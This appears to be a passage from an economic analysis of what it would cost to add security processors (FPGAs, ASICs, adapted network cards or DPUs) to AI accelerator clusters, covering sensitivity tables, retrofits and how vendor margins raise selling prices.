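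Security processors would add proportionally more to the cost of older clusters. Epoch AI's $9.3 billion estimate for the Colossus 1 site comes to $46,500 per GPU, so the host-link ASIC would add 2.5% and an FPGA on every host link would add 17%. Because the owner has already paid for the site, they may care more about its remaining value, which is lower than this estimate.

### Changing one input at a time

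Each row below changes one input from the central case and shows the new total per accelerator.

| Change | FPGA, host link | FPGA, one per server | ASIC, host link | Adapted network card | ASIC, scale-up link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | $7,790 | $1,700 | $1,180 | $1,150 | $3,290 |
| 10,000 accelerators | $13,640 | $7,550 | $8,600 | $7,000 | $15,710 |
| 1 million accelerators | $7,210 | $1,110 | $430 | $560 | $2,050 |
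| FPGA price of $1,000 | $3,790 | $1,200 | $1,180 | $1,150 | $3,290 |
| FPGA price of $10,000 | $12,790 | $2,320 | $1,180 | $1,150 | $3,290 |
| Three redundant copies | $22,070 | $3,800 | $2,230 | $7,060 | $8,560 |
| Links twice as fast | $14,930 | $2,750 | $1,530 | $1,640 | $5,200 |
| 72 accelerators per shared FPGA | $7,790 | $770 | $1,180 | $1,150 | $3,290 |

The ranking of the designs and the limits they meet depend on the number of accelerators. With a million accelerators, the host-link ASIC becomes the cheapest design. The host-link ASIC and the network card meet the 1% limit, the server FPGA meets 2% and the scale-up ASIC meets 5%. With 10,000 accelerators, even the cheapest design adds 11% to the price of each accelerator. Below about 25,000 accelerators, the server FPGA is cheaper than the host-link ASIC. Below about 14,000, even an FPGA on every host link is cheaper than the scale-up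 ASIC.

The ranking of the designs stays the same at any FPGA price between $1,000 and $10,000. At $1,000, the server FPGA would come within about $50 of the two cheapest designs and meet the 2% limit. At $10,000, an FPGA on every host link would exceed even the 20% limit. A better price quote would help a buyer decide whether an FPGA pilot is affordable, but it is unlikely to make FPGAs the cheapest choice for a large programme.

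Redundancy adds the most to the cost of the network card. The card is inexpensive only because it replaces one the operator needs anyway, and each extra copy would be a complete additional card, at about $3,000 including power. With three copies, only the host-link ASIC still costs no more than 5% of the accelerator's price, even though its estimate allows for three separate chip designs. These totals leave out the voting hardware. Voting only on decisions would avoid most of the increase.

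For links twice as fast, the table doubles all hardware and power costs but not engineering costs. This makes the host-link ASIC slightly cheaper than the network card. Doubling probably overstates the card's cost, since the ConnectX-8 costs little more than the ConnectX-7, which is half as fast. It may understate the cost of the ASICs, because faster lanes would need a new chip design.

An FPGA shared by 17 or more accelerators would be the cheapest option per accelerator, costing less than an adapted network card, provided that the accelerators' outside traffic still fit through a 400 Gb/s link. But this ranking is based only on price, and the scale-up ASIC could monitor most of the traffic that a shared FPGA misses.

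### Cards that racks already contain

Nvidia lists ConnectX-9 network cards and BlueField-4 DPUs among the standard parts of a Rubin rack. According to Chu and colleagues, the NVL72 has two ConnectX-9s per GPU, and Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin servers have one. The NVL72's two cards would cost $4,160 at the reseller price of a ConnectX-8. Each GPU's quarter share of a BlueField-4 adds an estimated $850–1,550, for a total of about $5,000–5,700. Buyers would already be spending about 3% of the data-centre cost on separate network processors, several times the estimated cost of a host-link ASIC.

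Large buyers probably pay less. Bernstein's networking budget for a Rubin rack is $1.27 million, of which switches, cables and backplanes account for about $1.07 million. If the remaining $200,000 pays for all 144 network cards and 18 DPUs, they cost about $1,235 each on average. A 20% security premium would then be about $250 per card instead of $416. The published breakdown doesn't itemize the remainder, so this is weak evidence for the assumption that cloud companies get large discounts.

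The data-centre base already includes these cards, so the central estimate counts only the extra cost of a security version. Retrofitting an existing cluster would cost the full $2,496, or about $3,230 with power and engineering. That is 5.2% of the GB200 base, so a retrofit would slightly exceed the 5% limit unless the owner could resell the old cards.

A security DPU that replaced the BlueField-4 at the same price would add only engineering costs, about $650 per accelerator. For a customer who would otherwise fit a plain ConnectX-9 in that slot, the DPU would cost an extra $330–1,030 per GPU. Either way, the total would be under 1% of the Rubin base. The DPU would guard only traffic entering or leaving the rack.

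### From parts cost to selling price

A vendor's gross margin is the share of the selling price left after production costs. The price is therefore the production cost divided by one minus the margin. At a 50% margin, the price is twice the cost, and at 75% it is four times. In Epoch AI's example, the extra memory that distinguishes an H200 from an H100 costs Nvidia about $1,000, so applying Nvidia's overall margin of about 75% would raise the price by about $4,000.

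If Nvidia added a security processor to its own boards and applied the same margin, the $192 of parts for a host-link ASIC would cost the buyer $768. The total would rise from $1,180 to $1,750, or 2.8% of the data-centre base, so the design would no longer meet the 2% limit. The total for the scale-up ASIC would rise to about $5,350, or 8.6%. An FPGA on every host link would cost about $25,600, or 41%.

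Margins also compound. The $72 price of the host-link ASIC already includes an assumed supplier markup that doubles the $36 manufacturing cost. Nvidia's margin would raise the price to $288, eight times the manufacturing cost. An accurate estimate of parts cost can therefore be far below what an AI developer pays.

Nvidia wouldn't have to charge this much to protect its profits. A B200 that costs $6,400 and sells for $35,000 has a gross margin of 81.7%. If Nvidia added the $192 of parts and raised the price by that amount, its margin would fall only to 81.3%. With a $5,950 FPGA card, the margin would fall to about 70%, so Nvidia would have a stronger reason to add a markup.

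Past pricing doesn't show whether buyers would pay the full multiple. Epoch AI notes that SemiAnalysis listed an average price of $24,000 for both the H100 and the H200 in 2024, though rounding may have hidden a difference. Epoch AI also expects complete servers and racks to have lower margins than the chips in them. Bernstein, however, expects Nvidia to pass higher memory costs on to its customers.

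Buyers could avoid Nvidia's margin by getting the security processor for an ordinary server's host link or network card from another supplier. But only the accelerator's maker can add the chip to the scale-up link, so buyers would have the least power to negotiate over the design with the most expensive custom silicon.
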